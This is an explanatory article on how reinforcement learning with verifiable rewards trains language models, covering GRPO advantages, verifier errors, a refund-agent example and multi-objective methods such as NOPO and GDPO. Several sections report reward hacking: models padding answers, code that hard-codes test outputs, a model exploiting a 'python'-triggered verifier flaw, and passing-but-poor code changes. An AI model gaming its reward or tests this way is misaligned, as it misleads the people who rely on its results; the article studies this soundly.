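# The limits of verifiable rewards: why reinforcement learning works on maths and code and struggles with many-sided, delayed and context-dependent outcomes

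## What is a verifiable reward, and how does a model learn from one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. For example, the model attempts a maths problem many times, and a program called the verifier compares each final answer with an answer key. The verifier returns a number for each attempt, called the reward, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines RLVR as training in which the reward comes from an automatic check rather than a model of what people prefer. Kyars's online textbook, *What is RLVR?*, covers checks on maths, code, formal proofs, the use of software tools, and the environments in which AI agents carry out longer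 tasks.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has driven much of models' recent progress in maths and programming. Rewards are harder to define for a lot of other paid work, because it has several goals at once, its results may take months to arrive, and what counts as good work varies with the country and the firm.

### The training loop

A language model's training begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model then has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly, though a plausible continuation can be wrong.

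Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model and repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same question. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.
2. The verifier checks each attempt and returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that question.
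4. It changes the parameters slightly, so that attempts that scored above average become more probable and those below average less so.

People have to supply the questions and a way to check the answers, but they don't have to show the model worked solutions. For maths and code, the checking can be quite simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against a set of test cases. Another check, with equal weight in the reward, covered the layout of the response.

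Verifiers can also check some instructions about writing, such as a word limit. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used 29,946 training prompts, of which exactly half were maths problems and the other half were requests with constraints like this.

### The GRPO update

Step 3 needs a rule for how far above or below average an attempt lies. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network alongside the language model to estimate how much reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the average of the group of attempts at one question as the expected reward. Each attempt then gets a number called its advantage:

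advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards in the group are. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it, which gives a standard deviation of √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

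Implementations differ in how they calculate the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by seven instead of eight, as statisticians often do with samples, gives a standard deviation of 0.463 and slightly smaller advantages (+1.62 and −0.54).

The same calculation for other numbers of correct attempts gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
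|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only one of eight answers succeeds, GRPO gives it a large positive advantage, and when only one fails, it gets an equally large negative advantage. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as one of GRPO's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

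The model learns nothing in the top and bottom rows, where all eight attempts are wrong or all eight are right. Every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the rewards don't make any attempt more or less likely, and the computation used for the eight attempts is wasted.

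So training needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Larger groups help with hard questions. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 (the size DeepSeek used for R1) will fail about 44% of the time, compared with about 4% for a group of 64 (the size Shao and colleagues used). If the model never gets the question right, a larger group doesn't help.

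Once each attempt has an advantage, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing these probabilities. It also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself.

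When the only check comes at the end of an attempt, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. If the model reaches the right answer after a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. This should mostly average out over many attempts, since detours will also turn up in failed attempts, but the signal from each attempt is imprecise.

Such a reward can still be very effective. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples, and named the result R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more alternative approaches, although the reward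 covered only the final answer and the layout.

### Verifiers, reward models and reward hacking

Before RLVR, the main use of reinforcement learning on language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The cycle is the same, except that a separate network, the reward model, scores the attempts. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. It can score work that has no answer key, such as a letter of condolence or a summary of a meeting.

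The drawback is that a reward model only predicts a judgement, and some of its predictions are wrong. In practice the judgement may not even be a person's. For the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answers in each pair four times. It kept only pairs with a clear difference and ended up with 66,000 of them. (Many developers now skip the reward model and ask a language model to grade the attempts directly, often against a written list of criteria.)

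Scoring errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in a one-off test, because training reinforces whatever scores above average. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, padded answers will get positive advantages, the model being trained will write more of them, and after enough steps it may pad everything. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. DeepSeek guarded against this length bias by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in its data similar in length.

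DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the paper, explains that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. It gives writing as an example of a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

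DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. In the last stage of training R1, the finished product, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. The two models went through different training, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that DeepSeek trusted preference-based rewards much less than rule-based ones.

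Lambert and colleagues tested this more directly. On a set of school maths problems, they compared training on the verifier's reward alone with training on that reward plus a reward model's score. The verifier's reward alone worked better, and the reward model's scores seemed mostly to add noise.

Verifiers are open to reward hacking too. A program that prints the expected output for each known test case will pass the tests without solving the problem. Lambert and colleagues also found over-optimisation on their prompts with constraints, where a response can satisfy the check and still be poor. "Verifiable" means only that a program can check some property of the attempt, which may not be the property people want. For a maths problem with one right answer, the two are very close.

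### A short history

The models in this history are old by the standards of 2026, but their training methods are still the basis of current practice.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) described large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and reported that performance kept improving with more of this training. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one try at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that OpenAI published little about how the training worked, so it's hard to say how closely it matched what people now call RLVR.

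The name comes from Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models released in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and used PPO rather than GRPO. They presented the method as a simplified form of earlier work on maths and code. Their gains were modest. The smallest model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on school maths problems, and a larger one that already scored 93.5% did not improve.

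DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with much larger gains and a published recipe. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* reports that essentially every major developer then released its own reasoning model. By December the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review quoted by Willison (2025). Willison also quotes Karpathy as writing that RLVR offered so much capability for the money that it took up computing power originally meant for pretraining.

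In 2026 RLVR is a standard stage of training, and developers can use a great deal of computing power on reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more computing power after pretraining than during it. That ratio is probably not typical. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% of all computing power for a model with 50 million parameters, rising to about 28% at 680 million. Leading models are far larger, so these figures are better evidence that the best share rises with model size than of what it should be today.

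Pretraining still matters a great deal. Rush reported in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining of Cursor's next model improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed.

Much of the training now involves agents, which take many actions in a software environment before anything checks the result. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes recent work on training agents as concentrated on verifiable tasks, with coding the largest share, and argues that most professional work is not verifiable. The company has an interest in making this argument because it developed its model for work that is hard to verify, but such jobs are easy to find.

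### A running example: refund requests

Consider an agent that decides refund requests for an online shop. A customer writes that a pair of shoes fell apart after five weeks, and the agent can refund the full price, offer part of it, send a replacement or refuse. The shop wants the agent to please customers, protect revenue, keep customers coming back over the following months, and obey the law in every country where it sells. A program can easily check parts of this, such as whether the money went to the right account and whether the refund was no more than the price of the shoes. To train the agent with GRPO, though, the shop needs one number for each of, say, eight attempts at the same request, and there are three difficulties in producing it:

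- **Several objectives.** A full refund pleases the customer and costs the shop money. Somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other before the eight attempts have an average at all.
- **Delay.** Whether the customer keeps buying from the shop will only become clear months later, after many other things have happened to that customer, while the training program needs its rewards before it can make the next update.
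- **Dependence on context.** The same refusal, in reply to the same message, may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, and a decision that suits one shop's policy may break another's. A verifier that sees only the message and the reply cannot tell these cases apart.

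## Why do maths and code suit this kind of training?

Maths and code meet almost every condition for this kind of training. A program can check an attempt in seconds, and the model can restart the same problem thousands of times. The internet is also full of worked maths and working code, which gave both subjects a head start that has little to do with checking. But the checks are less reliable than the word "verifiable" suggests, and a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one.

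### What a task needs

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives sudoku as an example, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve and very little time to check. Other tasks go the opposite way. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it's good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he breaks down into five properties:

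1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Fast:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scalable:** a computer can check many solutions at once.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. **Continuous reward:** it's easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

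People can give a task some of these properties by doing work in advance. Checking a competition answer from scratch may mean solving the problem again, but an answer key makes checking quick. A good set of test cases does the same for a program. So maths suits RLVR partly because people had already written and solved a huge number of problems.

The law is plausible, but Wei's evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves very few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with the easy ones.

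In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, Karpathy asks how far an AI can practise a task. He wants the environment to be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). As a result, he expects "jagged" progress, with models passing top experts at some tasks while lagging at those that need strategy or common sense.

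The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task can be easy to check and still be hard to train on. It also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of attempts can run in parallel in identical copies of an environment. This is simple for code, because a developer can copy a software project with a missing feature a thousand times and put an agent to work in each copy.

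Karpathy's first two conditions cover much of this, but not the need for identical copies, which matter because GRPO compares attempts at the same question with one another. If one attempt met an easier customer or a faster website than the next, some of the difference in reward would be due to luck. Models also learn little from each attempt (R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million), so each copy has to use few resources.

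Dwarkesh's main example is computer use, where a model operates websites and applications through the screen. It is often easy to check whether the model succeeded, for example whether it ordered the right item. Yet he found that models had improved much more slowly at this than at maths and code. If a thousand agents practised the same purchase on Amazon, the company would detect and block them. Developers can build clones of sites like Gmail and Slack for practice, but he reports that this takes a lot of labour.

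He admits there are other causes. Pretraining includes far less high-quality material with images than text. Video also fills up the model's context (the material it can work with at one time), because an hour takes about a million tokens. He doesn't estimate how much each cause matters, so computer use is only suggestive evidence about grindability.

Computer use has also improved since. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long per task. Dwarkesh had expected faster progress once models could build convincing clones themselves, but the scores don't show whether such clones led to the improvement.

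The table below applies all of these conditions to the refund desk and to two common verifiers, a proof checker and a suite of unit tests. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Each unit test runs a piece of a program and compares the result with the expected one.

| Condition | Proof checker | Unit tests | Refund desk |
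|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, once people agree on the formal statement | Mostly, though programmers disagree about what makes good code | Only for parts, such as the amount paid |
| Fast | Usually seconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds for the amount, months for customer loyalty |
| Scalable | Yes | Yes | Yes for payment records, no for real customers' reactions |
| Low noise | Yes | Some wrong programs pass | No, customers leave for many reasons |
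| Continuous reward | No, it accepts or rejects | Partly, as the share of tests passed | Yes, but in several units at once |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | No, the first reply changes the situation |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | No, each attempt needs a customer |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Grindable | Yes | Yes | Only with simulated customers |

The refund desk does better than a proof checker on continuous reward, because money and customer ratings vary by degree. Its biggest problem is that the shop can't send eight different replies to the same customer and see how each one turns out.

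### Advantages that have nothing to do with checking

Language models read and write text, and maths and code consist of text. The internet also holds line-by-line proofs and the source code of whole programs. Much less is public about refund decisions. Shops publish their policies and customers publish their complaints, but hardly anyone publishes the reasoning behind a decision along with what the customer did afterwards.

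These records also help with reinforcement learning. A model that has read millions of programs will solve some programming tasks before reinforcement learning begins, so GRPO has correct answers to reinforce.

AI developers also chose to invest in these subjects. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports a talk in which Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". The example was chess, at which GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5. Dubach's summary is that a model's capabilities depend on what developers put into its training.

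Programs can check work in both maths and software engineering, so checkability alone can't explain why different models lead in each. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares scores on an index by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The developers' priorities are a likely reason for the difference, though the index doesn't measure them.

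It's hard to say how much each of these causes contributed, because the subjects that are easiest to check also have the most written records and the most investment.

### Results up to late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems with definite answers. The hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a new record there by solving 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

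These scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another seven, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch AI was using for its tests, along with the problems themselves. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

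The most famous machine-checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files separately at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

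Checking was quick for a proof of this size. One independent checker took about 28 minutes and another just over three minutes, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report.

RLVR is only partly responsible for such results. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance.

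Verifiers also help after training. A trained model can propose many solutions, discard those that fail and try again. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve, which has found new results in mathematics, as a clever form of guess-and-check.

A problem can be too hard for AI models even when an excellent verifier is available. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Solutions had to pass Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. These problems have nearly all of Wei's properties, so poor verification doesn't explain the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom also quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about famous AI proofs: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

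### When wrong answers pass

A verifier with a low error rate can still reward more wrong answers than right ones if the problems are hard enough. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at very hard problems and gets 1% of them right. The verifier passes all 100 right attempts and 2% of the 9,900 wrong ones, which is 198. Of the 298 rewarded attempts, 66% are wrong. If the model got half of its attempts right, the same verifier would pass 5,000 right attempts and 100 wrong ones, so only 2% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

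The same effect appears in real data. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured it for the few public tests that come with programming problems. The tests caught 91% of a small model's wrong programs on a problem set called CodeContests and 88% on a harder set called TACO. Of the programs that passed, 21% were wrong on CodeContests and 65% on TACO. The tests caught errors almost equally well on both sets, but the model wrote far fewer correct programs for TACO.

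GRPO makes this worse in one respect, because an attempt gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group to pass. In the example where 1% of attempts are right, about two in three of these lone passes would be wrong.

However, the two-thirds figure overstates the usual damage. In that example, a right attempt always earns the reward, while a wrong one earns it only 2% of the time. If the verifier's mistakes are random, they are spread across many different wrong answers, and training reinforces none of them very often. The danger is a kind of wrong answer that passes every time, because training can make it steadily more common.

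*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found this pattern. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right ones didn't. The model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, researchers gave the verifier a flaw that the word "python" could trigger. The model learned to exploit it, and its real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% with a sound verifier.

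The direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks:

- **Answer keys** tend to reject right answers. A program that compares text may not recognise 0.5 as equal to 1/2, and Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based verifiers accept only 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average. The key can be wrong too. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them.
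- **Unit tests** more often accept wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. They can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from real software projects sometimes demand the details of one particular solution, since a programmer wrote them to check that solution.
- **Proof checkers** make very few mistakes about proofs, but they can't tell whether the formal statement means what people intended. A proof of a badly translated theorem will pass. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the proof was of the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had examined carefully.

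A right answer is also weak evidence of how the model found it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved with numerical shortcuts their author hadn't intended. The solutions were valid, but if the aim were to teach a model the intended method, rewarding these answers would not achieve it.

The harm from ordinary gaps in tests may be small, at least in short training runs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's from a newer set with about 105 per task. Zhang repeated this five times and then tested both versions on new tasks.

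The model trained with the weaker tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse on the new tasks. Its rewards had been about 8 points too high during training, and about half of the 2,821 suspect programs it was rewarded for had real bugs. But these errors didn't become more common over the 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made them. A larger model might find gaps in the tests that these small models missed, and longer training would give it more time to exploit them.

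### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Tests usually cover only part of what people want from a program. Software maintainers also care whether a change is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, all but 31 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

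Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower on average in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests, and the gap was 35 points without the adjustment. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others damaged existing code or failed to fix the original problem.

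METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each agent had one try, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic tools. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of rejected changes could be quite different for the models of late 2026.

If maintainers approve only 68% of the changes that their own projects once accepted, then even code only partly has Wei's first property, agreement on what a good solution is.

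### Learning only from failures

A program is correct only if it works for every input it might receive. One failed test proves that it's wrong, while a pass shows only that these particular tests found nothing. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), uses the failures and never directly reinforces a pass. It works as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a question, and the verifier sorts them into passes and failures.
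2. Training makes the failed attempts less likely. The passing attempts get no direct push in either direction.
3. The push against a failed attempt fades as that attempt becomes less likely than it was under a reference model. This keeps training from suppressing the same mistake forever.
4. The size of the update depends on the share of attempts that passed. If four of the 16 passed, the weight is 4/16 = 0.25. If none passed, the weight is zero.

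In its last step, NOPO skips questions on which every attempt fails, because failures show the model what to avoid but not what to do instead. When some attempts pass, the probability taken away from the failures can plausibly shift to correct answers. Without any passes, the model might just move from one kind of mistake to another.

Multiplying the weight by the share of attempts that failed roughly measures the total push. With four passes out of 16 it's 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, and with eight it's 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. NOPO therefore learns most from questions where about half of the attempts pass, and nothing when they all pass or all fail.

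Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on two small models, with four and eight billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 tries was correct. NOPO had the best average for both models. The smaller model averaged 52.9% with NOPO, 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training.

The results depend a great deal on the number of tries. The smaller model's scores on CodeContests were:

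| Training | Solved in 1 try | Solved within 16 tries | Solved within 512 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is clearly better for a user who wants one answer. NOPO preserves a wider variety of solutions, so the model solves more problems at least once in many tries. But someone then has to find the correct solution among the 512 tries, and that requires a complete verifier, which NOPO is meant to work without. NOPO may still be useful for exploration before other training, but Xu and colleagues didn't show that it makes a model more reliable on its first try.

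NOPO also needs a verifier that catches many mistakes. On olympiad maths problems, the model had to check its own answers and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. GRPO did slightly better than NOPO on these problems with the larger model, the only one of the ten comparisons in which NOPO didn't come first.

An online shop could apply NOPO to its refund agent, with checks that reject any refund that exceeds the price of the shoes or goes to the wrong account. Once the agent had learned to avoid those mistakes, all of its attempts would pass and training would stop, even if one attempt refunded the full price and another refused to pay anything.

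## What goes wrong when a task has several objectives?

A refund agent can pass every basic check and still have to choose between refunding the full price and refusing to pay. To train the agent on this choice, the shop has to score each reply on customer satisfaction and on revenue, then combine the two scores into one reward. Developers usually add the scores, which can rule out a compromise the shop would have liked. Adding them also loses information during training, though a partial fix exists. If the shop leaves an objective out of the sum, the agent may learn to sacrifice it.

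### Why a weighted sum can miss the compromise

A reward vector is a list with one score for each objective. Suppose the shop scores its policies from 0 to 10 on customer satisfaction and on revenue, and considers three of them:

- refund everyone in full: (10, 0)
- refund no one: (0, 10)
- refund everyone half the price: (4, 4)

Switching from any one of these options to another improves one objective and worsens the other. All three are therefore on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. A half refund that arrives a month late might score (2, 4). It isn't on the front, because a prompt half refund costs the same and pleases customers more.

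GRPO needs one number for each attempt. Scalarisation means turning the scores into that number, usually with a weighted sum:

reward = w × satisfaction + (1 − w) × revenue

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that satisfaction counts for more.

| Policy | Scores | Reward if w = 0.3 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
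| No refund | (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Half refund | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The half refund gets a reward of 4 whatever the weight. The rewards for the other two policies always add up to 10. At least one of them is therefore 5 or more, so the half refund never has the highest weighted sum.

This is a general problem. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that some of the best trade-offs can lie where the Pareto front curves inwards, and that no linear weighting gives these the highest score. On a graph of the refund scores, for example, the half refund lies below the straight line between the two extremes, which passes through (5, 5).

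The best policy also changes abruptly as the weight increases, from refusing everyone at 0.49 to refunding everyone at 0.51.

GRPO would quickly train the agent to stop offering half refunds. Suppose eight attempts at a request produce three full refunds, three refusals and two half refunds. With equal weights, the mean reward is 4.75. The full refunds and refusals each get an advantage of +0.58, and the half refunds get −1.73. Once the agent stops offering half refunds, every attempt earns 5, so the reward no longer influences the balance between full refunds and refusals.

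### Averages or single cases?

There is a good argument for rejecting the half refund, as the weighted sum does. If the agent tossed a coin for each customer and gave either a full refund or nothing, the scores would average (5, 5), which is better than the half refund on both objectives.

For revenue, the shop cares about the average, since it adds up its income anyway. But with the coin flip, customers with identical broken shoes get different treatment, so half are delighted, half are angry, and none has a satisfaction of 5.

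A shop that cares about each case can use another formula, such as the lower of the two scores. The half refund then gets 4 and both extremes get 0, so GRPO would favour the half refund. The shop has to apply this formula to each reply separately. If it averaged each score across replies first and then took the lower average, the coin toss would get 5 and again beat the half refund.

So a single number can represent this compromise, but only if it isn't a weighted sum and someone has first decided whether the goal concerns averages or single cases.

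### Different successes, same advantage

Even when the shop wants a weighted sum, GRPO loses some of the information in it. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, shows this with two attempts that each receive two rewards, either of which can be 0 or 1. For the refund agent, one reward could be for paying the right amount and the other for replying in the customer's language.

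Suppose a task has two rewards, each worth 1 point, and GRPO compares two attempts at it. If the first attempt earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both instead, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The second attempt therefore gets no more reinforcement for earning both rewards than for earning one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts.)

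Their fix is called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It changes the order of the calculation:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up, to get one advantage for each attempt.
3. Normalise these advantages again across the whole batch of questions, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

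After step 2, the advantages are ±0.71 when the better attempt earns one reward and ±1.41 when it earns both.

GDPO also makes the units of each reward irrelevant. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on a model that converts written music into programs, explains that the reward that varies most can dominate a sum. If the shop measured satisfaction on a ten-point scale and revenue in cents, differences in the sum would come almost entirely from revenue. GDPO prevents this, but it also ignores the size of the differences. If eight replies to a request differ in revenue by a few cents, their revenue advantages are as large as if they differed by $100.

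GDPO doesn't resolve real trade-offs. If one attempt gives a full refund and the other refuses, each attempt's satisfaction advantage is the exact opposite of its revenue advantage, so with equal weights the two cancel out. With equal weights, the advantages also sum to zero for every attempt in an example from Liu and colleagues, where three attempts each earn exactly one of two rewards. They present it as a case where GDPO keeps a distinction that GRPO loses, but only the separate advantages differ. GDPO also still uses a weighted sum within each group, so the half refund can't rank first in a group that includes both a full refund and a refusal.

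### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to use software tools, rewarding correct use and correct format separately. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Models trained with a seemingly simpler remedy, GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, never used the right format.

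They then trained three models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME, one of their five maths tests. Each cell shows the accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
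| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives here, but all three models became less accurate than they were before. Much shorter responses may well be worth a few points of accuracy, but that depends on what the user pays for long responses and loses from wrong answers. The experiment doesn't measure either.

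Across the five tests and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one. GDPO improves on GRPO, but less consistently than the paper's abstract suggests.

The experiments also showed that changing a reward's weight can have little effect on a model's behaviour. Short responses are easier to learn than correct ones, so the models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. To correct this, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, but the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly made a difference.

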